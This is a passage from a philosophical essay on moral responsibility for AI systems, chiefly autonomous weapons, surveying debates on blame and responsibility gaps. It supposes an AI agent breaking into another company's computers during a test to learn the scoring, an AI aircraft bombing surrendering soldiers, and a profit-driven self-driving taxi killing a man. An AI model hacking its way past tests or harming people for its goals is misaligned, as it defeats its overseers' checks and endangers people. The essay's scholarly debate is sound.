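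This argument is about whether armies should use such weapons, but it also bears on blame. We condemn a racist for his motives, but if a weapon has no motives, we cannot condemn it for bad ones.

The argument depends on the premise that machines lack the mental states involved in acting for a reason, which are usually taken to be beliefs and desires. For example, a man answers the telephone because he wants to talk to his friend and believes she is calling. Without some such belief and desire, his hand might move, but he would not be acting for a reason.

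Purves and his co-authors also argue that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, so no programmer could give a machine moral judgement. Véliz agrees about the rules and gives the example of a robot told not to make people cry, which will then refuse to vaccinate children. Engineers can add an exception for vaccines, but sooner or later the robot will meet a case that they didn't think of. Semler replies that this is a problem with how engineers program machines, and that a moral agent without consciousness would not have to follow a rulebook. A network that learns from examples doesn't follow a rulebook that anybody wrote, but it may learn to respond to something that merely tends to accompany what matters, like the mud around the tanks.

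A being is exempt from blame because it cannot act for moral reasons at all, not just because it fails to act for the right ones. A soldier who spares prisoners only because he fears a court martial fails to act for the right reasons, but he is certainly to blame if he shoots one when nobody is looking. Toddlers are exempt because they want things and act to get them but have no idea of wrongdoing. The same may be true of some people with advanced dementia. We would want to exempt both groups, so the argument does better here than the one from consciousness. But someone still has to show that machines have no beliefs or desires, which several philosophers doubt.

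### Values from a factory

Suppose a neuroscientist operates on a sleeping gardener, a gentle woman who then wakes up wanting above all to kill her neighbour. She thinks it over calmly and does it. She controls her movements and knows what she is doing, but many people would say she is not responsible, because the desire came from the neuroscientist.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in "Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents" (2019) that every robot is in roughly the gardener's position, because engineers give it goals and values that it cannot get rid of. Altehenger and colleagues quote them as saying that this "concerns all robots by their very nature", so it would still apply to a robot that felt pain and acted for reasons, however intelligent it was.

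The key premise is that an agent's responsibility depends on where its values came from, and not just on what they are now. But nobody chooses their first values. People get them from genes, parents and schoolteachers, and most still become responsible adults. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore rely on the further point that a robot cannot shed what its makers gave it, whereas people can come to reject what their parents taught them.

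A man who has spent his whole life in an armed sect, and has never heard anyone question it, may be as unable to give up its values as a robot is to give up its programming. Wolf might exempt him from blame, along with JoJo, the dictator's son, but Scanlon would not.

Machines that learn also complicate the comparison. The neuroscientist knew which desire she was implanting. Engineers who train a network choose the data and the training procedure, but the network may end up with an aim that none of them wanted, in which case nobody has manipulated it into having that aim. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the network did not choose the aim either, and that a responsible agent needs some control over how it became what it is. It is hard to say how much control would be enough. Galen Strawson has argued that true responsibility would require complete control, so nobody is truly responsible.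 On that view, machines are exempt from blame, and so are the people who built or launched them.

Altehenger and colleagues answer that the objection confuses whether someone is ruthless with whether it is fair to punish him. A bad upbringing, or manipulation by an evil neuroscientist, may make it unfair to punish a ruthless man, but it does not make him any less ruthless.

### Agents without minds

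People who reject exemption mean different things by it. Floridi and Sanders thought that a machine could do evil without being responsible for it, an idea they developed in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They call something an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. If it can also cause moral good or harm, they count it as a moral agent, even if it has no mind.

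Floridi and Sanders argue that a machine can be a moral agent, but they do not conclude that it deserves blame. In their sense, a moral agent is "accountable" for a harm simply because it is the source of the harm, while responsibility also requires the right intentions. They give the example of a rescue dog that finds people under the snow. The dog is a source of moral good and gets plenty of praise, but as far as it knows it is playing a game. Véliz objects that a tornado also operates without human help, and that calling something a moral agent already implies that we can judge it as one.

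It would be fairly easy to find out whether a present-day weapon meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. A weapon that keeps learning while in use probably does, but one whose network the engineers froze before delivery may not, because it can no longer change its own rules. The answer makes little difference to blame, though, since Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" for beings that nobody would want to punish.

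Christian List's "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) compares AI systems with companies. If a ferry sinks because the company running it skimped on repairs, people blame the company, even though it is not conscious. According to Altehenger and Menges's "The Point of Blaming AI Systems" (2024), List counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. To be responsible, it must also be a moral agent, with knowledge of what it is doing and control over it. List thinks existing AI systems may well fall short, but he sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware would disqualify a system.

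Companies show that a responsible agent need not be a single conscious being. They don't show that one could exist with no consciousness in it at all, since, as Semler notes, companies have conscious members. A defence ministry, for example, can review a mistaken air raid only because people in the ministry read the reports and decide to change the rules.

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, also thinks that states and other organisations can be moral agents, so she cannot dismiss machines just for not being human. She asks instead whether they can deliberate, reflect on their actions and the likely consequences, evaluate their reasons and act on the result. She finds that current machines lack this "reflexive autonomy", including both ChatGPT and the Super aEgis II, an armed robotic sentry that has been tested in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Erskine worries that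 people who believe machines have this autonomy will shift responsibility onto what are really their own tools.

### A ruthless taxi

Altehenger and colleagues think some machines are already blameworthy, or soon will be. They begin with Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about making money. One night he comes upon a man lying in a long, narrow lane. He can't drive round him, and going back would take time. His passengers are busy talking and nobody else is about, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose goal is to maximise profit, registers the same facts and does the same thing. If Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to the man's life, it seems Tesber should be too.

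They mean that Tesber is blameworthy in the attributability sense, in which an act shows something about the agent's character. It would be correct to call Tesber ruthless and to disapprove of it. They do not claim that anyone should resent Tesber or that it deserves punishment.

Altehenger and colleagues take their account of blame from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this account, an agent is blameworthy for an act if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains the act. These desires must be intrinsic, meaning desires for a thing for its own sake. So Altehenger and colleagues have to show that a machine can have desires, and that the desires it lacks can explain what it does.

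Whether a machine can have desires depends on what a desire is. Many philosophers think that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and Tesber does seem disposed to do whatever it calculates will make money. Arpaly and Schroeder think that to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. Suppose Louis is learning to dance, and his partner smiles when he moves the correct foot. The smile strengthens the connection between what he saw and the step he took, so he is more likely to take that step again. On this theory, Louis's desire for people to smile at him consists in their smiles having this effect on his learning.

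Reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI systems, works similarly. The program tries various actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score higher. If Tesber learns from its profits this way, it wants profit. Only philosophers who think desires are a matter of feeling have an obvious reason to say Tesber wants nothing, and Altehenger and colleagues think even they can't be certain.

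It is harder to explain an event by something that was missing. If the crops fail, we might say it was because the rains didn't come. The crops would also have survived if aliens had made every living thing on Earth immortal, but nobody would give that as the reason. The difference, according to Arpaly and Schroeder, is that the rains could easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could easily have had a desire not to kill people, because its programmers could have given it one, and then it would have stopped. Nobody could give a dog or a toddler such a desire as easily, so they are not to blame.

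The same reasoning applies to weapons. A combat drone that wants only to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets, would show ill will. If that is right, the claim that an AI weapon has no ill will is false for this drone, so the three-step argument doesn't show that it isn't evil.

However, Altehenger and colleagues distinguish Tesber from a dog in an odd way. Tesber would have stopped if its programmers had done their work differently, which sounds like a reason to criticise the programmers. They leave open whether the programmers are to blame as well, but it is not clear why the programmers' carelessness should make Tesber worse than a dog. If scientists found a cheap way to give dogs moral scruples, the same reasoning would make every dog that bit a child blameworthy, including dogs that had never been given scruples. Altehenger and colleagues say that they could live with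 blaming some animals, since blame in their sense is so mild. But the milder it is, the less it has to do with what people want when they ask who is to blame for a massacre.

To apply their account to a real weapon, we would have to find a desire in it. That may be difficult if Arpaly and Schroeder are right about desire. A network that learned to tell tanks from buses by matching labels did not learn from rewards as Louis did. And if engineers freeze a drone's network before it goes to war, the drone no longer has a working reward system, however they trained it, so it may not want anything. The simpler theory, on which a desire is a disposition to act, may be too easy to satisfy. A heat-seeking missile is disposed to steer towards hot engines, but hardly anyone thinks it wants to reach them. Defenders of the theory would reply that the missile has no beliefs about how to reach them. They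 are probably right, but they then have to explain what a drone's software has that the missile's lacks.

### Four capacities

Semler sets a much higher standard for moral agency than Floridi and Sanders do. She thinks a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. But she argues that a being could do all of this without consciousness, by which she means having experiences that feel like something from the inside.

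Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and many of these have no particular feel. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. She may want a pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

Moral concepts look harder for a machine to have, especially the concept of pain. Semler accepts that a being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept. But it could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. We rely on that sort of knowledge when we think about anyone's pain but our own. Similarly, a blind person can have the concept of red.

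Someone responds to a moral reason if, for example, he notices that the quick way home would injure a bystander, counts this against going that way, and takes the longer route. He must also be able to choose differently if the reasons were different, so he would have gone the quick way if nobody had been standing there. Understanding requires a bit more. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words, and working out what it implies for a similar case. None of these obviously requires feelings.

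Semler then disputes Véliz's claim that understanding needs some experience of pain. Having been sad does not make people understand depression, and someone who has never had to flee her country can still see why it matters that another person is a refugee. We think it is wrong to hurt octopuses, although we have no idea what it is like to be one. Véliz could answer that all these people have felt something. Semler admits that no known being understands morality without any experience, so her own claim is partly speculation. But she asks what that small amount of experience adds. The question is reasonable, because flinching is only one way to find out that an action would hurt somebody.

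Semler herself says that philosophers who think responsibility depends on emotions will not be convinced. Strawson, who tied blame to resentment, is one of them, and it is unclear how a machine that could never feel guilty could fit into his account.

Semler does not think that any such machine exists yet. In her doctoral thesis, Semler (2025), *On Artificial Moral Agency*, which Véliz helped to supervise, she concludes that large language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. She reaches this conclusion under two theories of belief, one based on patterns of behaviour and the other on representations inside the system. She also finds that existing systems have very little of the competence that moral agency requires. Véliz agrees with her about the machines that existed in January 2025, though they disagree about what machines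 could become.

AI agents have since become better at pursuing goals on their own. Suppose one of them, during a test, breaks into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored. It would be natural to describe this in terms of what the agent wanted. Altehenger and colleagues could take that description literally, while someone who shares Semler's doubts could call it only a convenient way to predict what software will do. The break-in would not settle who is right, because they disagree about what it takes to want something, not about what the agent did.

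It also would not show that the agent could respond to moral reasons. Testing that would require checking whether the agent gives up a goal when it learns that pursuing it would wrong somebody, and whether it does so in situations unlike those in its training. The test would also have to establish that the agent changed course because of the moral reason rather than some word in the prompt. A well-written answer about why it is wrong to bomb hospitals would be weak evidence, since language models are trained on many such answers. A network that scores each building on a map is much further from passing, because it has no way to consider an objection.

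### Blaming it anyway

Altehenger and Menges think it could be worth blaming a machine even if it did not deserve blame, although not as retribution. They doubt there is anything good about making the guilty suffer, and in any case blame can't hurt a machine that has no feelings. Robert Sparrow has made a similar claim about punishing machines. Véliz says that locking up a robot would be "mere staging", because losing your freedom is a punishment only if you value it.

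Blame might still change what the machine does. Engineers could collect people's complaints and use them to reprogram it, or build a system that learned from the complaints directly. Altehenger and Menges point out that blame might even work better on machines than on people, who often know they should change and don't, or get angry and blame someone else.

But this kind of blame is just feedback. If a missile battery mistakes an airliner for a missile, the crew can tell the engineers so without being angry with the battery. In reinforcement learning, people sometimes call a low score a "punishment", but engineers routinely give low scores to programs that have harmed no one, such as those that crash simulated cars. As Wallace objected to Schlick, a penalty can do good without anyone deserving it. Floridi and Sanders suggested modifying a harmful artificial agent, cutting it off from the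 network or deleting it. All three might protect people, and it would make sense to do any of them to a machine that was certain to cause harm but had not done so yet, whereas it would be unjust to punish a person for something she had not done.

Altehenger and Menges think that blame also has uses that do not depend on its target. People still condemn slaveholders who died long ago and will never apologise, because talking about what they did helps the living think about right and wrong. Pedestrians who protest about a self-driving car that puts speed before their safety are standing up for themselves, whether or not the car can register the protest. Blame can tell a victim that you are on her side. It can also change a relationship, as when the users of an unreliable system stop relying on it.

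In most cases, people could get these benefits by blaming someone else. Villagers can protest by shouting at the drone that killed their relatives, but they can also march to the army base, where they may get an answer. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine can distract people from the designer or company that is really at fault, but reply that sometimes nobody else is at fault, or the culprit is absent when the victim needs support. Culprits are often absent in war, where the people who planned an attack may be in another country, but that is also when an army benefits most if everyone is angry with a machine.

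### Ships, swords and locomotives

Some researchers would like the law to be able to sanction AI systems without first deciding whether they are conscious. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so a program might be open to sanctions without having the right to vote. They are thinking partly of programs with no owner. If a program earned enough to pay for its own servers, it could go on running for years after its owner died, and if it then harmed someone, there might be nobody left to sue.

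Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI system's money or "arrest" its software. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and, if the owners do not come forward to defend it, sell it to pay the people it has harmed. This practice was adopted because owners were often abroad or hidden behind other companies, not because lawyers thought ships were conscious. List has made a related proposal, under which an AI system would have assets or insurance behind it to pay fines and compensation.

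This proposal would do less for the victims of weapons than for the victims of a runaway trading program. Most military systems belong to a state, which is easy to find, even if it is hard to sue. The proposal might be more useful if a militia launched a drone and then disappeared, but there would probably be no money in the drone's name to compensate victims. A manufacturer might also put a small sum in the machine's name and tell victims to sue the machine instead of the company.

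Until 1846, English law allowed the Crown to confiscate an object or animal that had caused someone's death, or to take its value instead. The object or animal was called a deodand, from the Latin for something "to be given to God". A coroner's jury decided what had caused the death and how much the deodand was worth. In theory the money went to charity.

William Blackstone set out the rules in the first volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). If a man climbed up the wheel of a parked cart, fell off and died, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the cart was moving and ran him over, the owner forfeited the whole cart. It did not matter whether the owner had done anything wrong. If someone borrowed your sword and killed a man with it, you lost the sword.

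The owner bore the loss of such a sword, although Blackstone says that the law treated the sword itself as an "accursed thing". Juries knew this, and often set a very low value if they thought the owner was innocent. When they were angry with him, they could set a high one. On Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western Railway train ran into a landslip at Sonning, near Reading, and several passengers died. The inquest jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and its wagons, expecting the railway company to pay it.

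A large deodand gave a railway company a reason to be more careful, even when it was not at fault. It did little for the bereaved, who had no right to the money. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which let families claim damages from the person or company whose wrongful act or neglect had caused the death.

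## Can a machine kill wrongly with no one responsible?

If an autonomous weapon killed someone, it would sometimes be clear who was to blame. An engineer might have programmed it to hunt civilians, or an operator might have sent it on an attack he knew was unlawful. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), calls these easy cases. In a hard case, the weapon kills people it should not have, although nobody intended their deaths or was careless.

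In a responsibility gap, investigators could learn everything that everyone did and still find no one to blame. This differs from being unable to find the culprit. If you step in chewing gum, the person who dropped it is to blame even if you never learn who it was. It also differs from having several culprits, as when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987 and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that several people were responsible for that disaster, and the difficulty was working out how much each of them had contributed.

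### Machines that keep learning

The idea that learning machines create such gaps comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the usual rule that a machine's manufacturer or operator answers for what it does. The manufacturer is responsible if a chainsaw flies apart at normal speed, but the owner is responsible if the saw works perfectly and he cuts down his neighbour's apple tree with it. The rule seems fair because each had control over what went wrong.

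In 1999 Sony released AIBO, a robot dog that could adjust its walk to suit its owner's house. Suppose one of these dogs learns to gallop on kitchen tiles and knocks over a toddler. No engineer wrote the gallop into its program, and the owner didn't teach it. The dog didn't malfunction either, since Sony designed it to find better ways of walking.

Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does, and that they lack this control if they cannot predict its behaviour. He concluded that the makers and operators of a learning machine are not morally or legally responsible for what it does, because they cannot predict its behaviour even in principle. He thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot resolve.

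Whether this is convincing depends on what people have to predict. Sony could easily have foreseen that a moving robot might trip a small child, even if it could not have foreseen the gallop. The argument works best for a machine that keeps learning after its makers sell it. An army can remove one source of surprises by freezing a weapon's network before sending it into battle. Others remain, because even engineers who understand a drone completely cannot say what it will do in an unmapped tunnel.

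### The surrendering soldiers

The best-known version of the problem comes from *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007), written when the United States Army hoped to have a "robot army" ready by 2012. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI system, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The system has reasons for doing this, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that killing these men would frighten others. If a human pilot did this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try when there is no pilot.

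If the programmers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, whoever used it anyway took over the responsibility. If the weapon is really autonomous, it will also sometimes make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who ordered the mission seems a better candidate. An officer who orders a barrage is held responsible when a shell hits the wrong house, and armies would like to treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow thinks this becomes less fair as the weapon chooses more for itself. If the officer's orders don't determine which targets it attacks, she is held responsible for a choice she didn't make.

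That leaves the machine, which Sparrow rules out because he doubts any punishment could make it suffer. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to answer for what they do.

Sparrow then adds the moral premise that an army can fight justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks we can't do this when an autonomous weapon kills, so he concludes that using one would be unethical. He thinks "the least we owe our enemies" is to accept responsibility for their deaths, and that an army that won't do so treats them like vermin.

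The argument fails if the programmers, the officer or the machine is responsible. It also fails if an army can fight justly even when no one is responsible for some of the deaths.

### Whose decision was it?

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard objects that Sparrow's idea of an autonomous weapon is incoherent. Sparrow needs the weapon to make real decisions, since otherwise the officer would have no excuse, but he also needs it not to be responsible for them. If the weapon doesn't really decide anything, Robillard argues, it is carrying out decisions that people made when they designed it and sent it out, and those people are responsible for them.

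Much of the force of Sparrow's example comes from the word "deliberately". Suppose instead that the weapon bombed the column because its network had learned to recognise columns of soldiers but had never learned what a white flag meant. The result would be just as terrible, but it would look like the failure of a machine that somebody should have tested with white flags, rather than a crime with a missing criminal.

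However, Robillard's choice between real decisions and no decisions leaves out agents that make decisions but aren't responsible for them. A toddler who decides to throw her cup is one example. Sparrow could say that his weapon is like the toddler. This would keep his idea coherent, but it would do little to excuse the officer, because we don't excuse adults who leave toddlers alone with loaded guns. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes the same argument against Sparrow with the child soldier example. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible.

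Robillard's account is also more convincing for some weapons than for others. If engineers write a rule that a battery must fire at anything above a certain speed, the battery is carrying out their decision when it shoots down an airliner. But nobody decided that a weapon should ignore white flags. The engineers chose some photographs and a training procedure, and none of them knew that the resulting weapon would not recognize white flags. They may be to blame for not finding out, but that would be blame for carelessness, not for a decision to kill men who were surrendering.

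### What the commander controls

Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that Sparrow underestimates the officer's control. She cannot steer the weapon once it is in the air, but she can decide not to launch it, so whether it harms anyone still depends on her. Officers have always been in roughly this position. A general doesn't move his soldiers' arms and may never learn which of them fired, but the attack happens because he ordered it.

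This kind of dependence is not enough for blame. The surrendering soldiers would also be alive if the finance minister had refused to pay for the weapon, or if the officer's parents had never met. The officer is different because she knew what sort of weapon she was launching.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* supports this with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her, but he knew when he got in that he might have a seizure. Similarly, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know whether, where or when it will kill civilians, but she knows that it might, or should know, because finding out is part of her job. According to the chapter, there could still be a gap in responsibility if the weapon did something nobody could have foreseen, but people can foresee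 that it might kill the wrong people.

Whether we blame the driver depends on how risky the drive was. Suppose he has not had a seizure for ten years, his doctor has told him he may drive, and he is taking his injured son to hospital. He still knows a seizure is possible. Most of us would not blame him, though we might think he owes the cyclist a visit and some help with her bills.

The chapter can call even this driver responsible because it defines a responsible person as a candidate for punishment, who may not end up being punished. Sparrow was asking for more than that, because he wanted someone to put on trial for a war crime. An officer who took a careful and reasonable risk has to explain what she did but is not a war criminal. So the chapter shows that lack of control is not an excuse, but it leaves open whether anyone is to blame when a reasonable risk turns out badly.

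Responsibility can also be reduced without disappearing. The chapter describes a soldier hunting a terror suspect with a drone. The drone reports that it has found him, and the soldier gives the order to fire. Because of a manufacturing fault, the drone has identified the wrong person. The soldier is still responsible to some extent, but less than if he had walked up to the wrong man and shot him with a pistol.

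### Risks worth taking

In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted that some deaths might be nobody's fault, but denied that this makes autonomous weapons wrong. They compared the weapons to other things engineers build to a certain tolerance. For example, a town might build a bridge to withstand any flood likely to happen within 200 years. If a worse flood destroys it, the people who fall into the river may have nobody to blame, but that doesn't mean building the bridge was wrong.

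Often there would be someone to blame. If the builders used cheap steel, they are responsible for the collapse, and if the town council planned only for the floods of the next ten years, the council is responsible. In the same way, a government could set a standard for how often an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong target. If the weapon fails to meet the standard because it is badly made, the manufacturer is to blame. If the standard was too lax, the government is to blame. A death would be nobody's fault only if the standard was reasonable, the weapon met it and the officer used the weapon as she should.

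Simpson and Müller therefore think the main question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. People who use a bridge get something in return for the danger, but people in a war zone usually get nothing from the enemy's weapons. So, roughly, the weapon should not put civilians in more danger than human soldiers doing the same job would.

It would be hard to tell whether a weapon meets this standard. Civil engineers have long records of floods, but an army about to invade a city has never fought there with this weapon against this enemy. The government that sets the standard also wants to use the weapon, and the people it endangers cannot vote that government out.

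Sparrow can reply that the weapon picks people out and attacks them, which a collapsing bridge does not do. But suppose we somehow knew that soldiers would wrongly kill ten villagers and that machines would wrongly kill two. Sending the soldiers would give the families someone to put on trial, but eight more people would die. I doubt many villagers would choose the soldiers.

### Four kinds of gap

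Part of the disagreement comes from treating several problems as one. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. Suppose a weapon attacks a wedding party. If no one deserves blame for the deaths, there is a culpability gap, which is the gap Matthias and Sparrow had in mind. If the operator cannot explain, even to herself, why the attack happened, there is a gap in moral accountability. If the defence ministry cannot or will not explain it to parliament and the families, there is a gap in public accountability. A gap in active responsibility arises before the attack, when the engineers and officers do not know what they should do to prevent such attacks, or lack the means or motive to do it.

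Learning machines cause only some of these gaps. A ministry that keeps its files secret can leave families without an explanation after a bombing that involved no AI. Closing one gap may also leave the others open. Software that shows the operator why the weapon targeted the wedding would help her explain the attack without making her guilty of it. A court might convict the operator, and the families might still never learn why the weapon targeted that house.

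### The wish to punish

In 2016, the legal philosopher John Danaher described a different sort of gap, which he called a retribution gap. When someone is badly hurt, people tend to look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. But as robots do more of the things that can hurt people, there will be more cases with no such culprit, because the robot cannot deserve punishment and the people behind it do not.

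Danaher thought this was dangerous because the anger does not go away when it has no proper target. A court under pressure might make a scapegoat of the sergeant who switched the weapon on. If the court acquits everyone, people may lose faith in the law. Danaher also saw an opportunity for reformers who reject the idea that people should suffer merely because they deserve it, since these cases might lead the public to question that idea too.

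Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, proposes to fill the responsibility gap by punishing the robot. He thinks engineers should try to build military robots that respond to moral considerations and to blame, and that punishing such a robot could make sense. His proposal doesn't cover the weapons armies have now, which cannot register criticism.

Wanting to punish someone does not show that anyone deserves punishment. The jury that imposed a £1,000 forfeit on a locomotive after the Sonning accident may have been angry whether or not the railway company had done anything wrong. A retribution gap is therefore not evidence against the sergeant, but it is a reason to protect him and perhaps to explain verdicts better.

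### Would a gap matter?

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who worry about responsibility gaps should say more about when they occur and why they would be bad. If people are responsible for the risks they carelessly take, gaps will be rarer than Matthias and Sparrow suggested. If a gap does occur, it is not obvious why that would be bad.

A culpability gap arises only when everyone has been careful enough. An officer who launches a weapon without reading the test results is to blame for what follows, so she cannot count on a gap to protect her. The fear that nobody will be careful if nobody can be punished is more reasonable if courts cannot tell careful officers from careless ones, but that is a problem of evidence.

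*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that punishment is not the only way to prevent a mistake from recurring. If a hiring program ignores all letters from women, a programmer may be able to correct it without anyone having to suffer. Punishment can also affirm that the victim mattered, but the chapter argues that a funeral does this too.

If a drone kills a farmer, his family's funeral for him shows that he mattered to them, but they may want the army that killed him to acknowledge that he mattered. An admission, an apology and money for his children would come closer to what they are owed than a funeral does, and the army can offer all of these without finding anyone guilty.

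This suggests an answer to Sparrow's claim about what we owe our enemies. Armies can arrange for someone to answer for every death, if that is what he means. But if he means that someone must be to blame, his principle would also rule out ordinary war. A pilot may lawfully and carefully bomb a barracks that seemed empty and kill a boy who had climbed in to steal copper. There may be no one to blame for the boy's death, but few people would conclude that all bombing is wrong.

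Sparrow later put less weight on the gap. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) grants that the case for letting machines choose targets in some restricted settings is stronger than critics had admitted. He still thinks something is wrong with using them, but he now looks for the problem in a lack of respect for the people they kill.

### Blame accepted in advance

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the debate over responsibility gaps to the older dispute over Strawson's view that being responsible depends on the practice of holding people responsible. Every writer they examine who believes in such gaps rejects that view. If Strawson is right, people might be able to close a gap by changing their practices, perhaps by letting someone volunteer to take responsibility.

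Champagne and Tonkens propose such a change in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015). They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything that happens in a war. They suggest that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even if her agreement is her only connection to it. A general would answer for events she could neither predict nor prevent, in return for the prestige of her position.

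People can agree to take on another person's debts, but not their guilt. If you guarantee your brother's loan and he stops paying, you owe the bank money you never spent. But if you promised to take the blame for any murder he committed, you would not become a murderer when he killed someone, and a court that imprisoned you would be punishing an innocent person. Similarly, a general can promise to explain, resign or compensate the victims, but she can't make herself blameworthy by signing something.

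The blank cheque might still be useful, because a general who expects to lose her career if a weapon goes wrong will probably ask hard questions before she signs. If no general is willing to sign, the government should consider whether they know of problems with the weapon.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard worried that attaching responsibility to high office would make it nominal and produce scapegoats. They proposed a "moral gambit" instead, which Chomanski (2023) examines in detail in *A Moral Bind?*. Under this proposal, the people who design, build or use an autonomous weapon know that it may do something unpredictable, hope that it won't, and accept responsibility if it does. They have to accept it freely, so an army cannot order anyone to take the gambit. They also need to understand what they are accepting, which requires good technical knowledge, ethical audits, a way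 to put mistakes right, and weapons whose workings people can interpret.

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons whose users do not intend to kill people, such as a system for disabling vehicles. With a lethal weapon, the person taking the gambit would be betting other people's lives. Even enemy soldiers, who can expect people to try to kill them, have not agreed to die because somebody lost a bet. So the proposal doesn't close the gap in Sparrow's example, but it does give another reason not to use the aircraft.

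It is also unclear how much accepting responsibility contributes. An officer who recklessly uses a weapon near a school is to blame for the injuries even if she refused to accept responsibility. If she took every reasonable precaution, accepting responsibility doesn't make her reckless. She may be accepting a duty to answer for the harm, which is worth having, but Taddeo and Blanchard wanted her to accept blame as a judgement on her own character.

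Chomanski's more practical objection is that armies seldom hold their own people to account. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, along with two other adults and seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack on its troops, then called it a tragic mistake. Investigators found no violation of the law, and in December the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's 2014 report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which describes a system where commanders decide whether cases go to trial and investigators rely largely on soldiers' own accounts.

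Journalists around the world covered the Kabul strike. A weapon that breaks someone's leg in a remote province would get much less attention, so Chomanski doubts that an officer who took the gambit and lost would face any consequences. He admits that she might still feel guilty and that people outside the army could blame her.

If armies did enforce the gambit, he worries that officers might instead become too cautious, because people would blame them for a weapon that went wrong but not for lives it could have saved. He compares them to officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. In the early 1980s, a team there was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but refused to sign because approving it so quickly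 would look bad if anything went wrong.

Chomanski concedes that soldiers may tolerate more risk than drug regulators do. He thinks more research is needed to tell whether these faults are serious enough to justify looking for a different solution, and he doesn't argue that armies should give up on the gambit. Neither danger affects who deserves blame, because a guilty officer is still guilty if the army fails to punish her.

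### Blaming the group

When no individual is to blame, the organisation might be. Isaac Taylor argued in 2020 that an organisation may have controlled a weapon even if none of its members did, and that the companies that design such weapons are the most promising candidates. His argument draws on List and Philip Pettit's account of group responsibility, which requires that the group face a choice between right and wrong, be able to understand that choice, and control which option it takes.

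Suppose ten teams at a company each make a small, sensible change to a weapon, and the changes together make it dangerous. No team could have known this, but the company could have found out by testing the finished weapon, and it had the money and staff to do so. It seems fair to blame the company, though perhaps some manager should have ordered the test.

The account is harder to apply to everyone involved in making and using a weapon. One firm collects the images, another trains the network, a third builds the aircraft, a ministry buys it and a squadron flies it. They don't make decisions together, so they may not form a group that can choose anything. And if nobody could have foreseen the harm, no company could have either, so the responsibility gap exists for organizations as well as individuals.

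Blaming a group can also be unfair to its members. If a court fines the company so heavily that it closes, the cleaners lose their jobs along with the managers. An engineer who argued for more testing may share the blame for a decision she opposed.

Miller (2025) avoids these difficulties by treating collective responsibility as something that individuals have together, so that a group cannot be responsible unless its members are. He describes a soldier who sees a man digging and thinks he may be burying a bomb. A drone films the man, analysts study the pictures and conclude that the soldier was right, their commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each of them does a separate job, but they share an aim and rely on one another to achieve it. Miller holds that each is responsible for what he did himself and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

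Miller thinks the same applies to autonomous weapons. Leaders who use a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are responsible if it causes unjust harm, and designers, manufacturers and operators who knew this share the responsibility. In a policy note from April 2025, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) wrote that "there is not a moral responsibility gap". In his article that October, he added "arguably" to this claim. The caution seems right, because his argument is about people who knew or should have known of the danger, and in the hard cases people knew of a danger and had good reason to take the risk.

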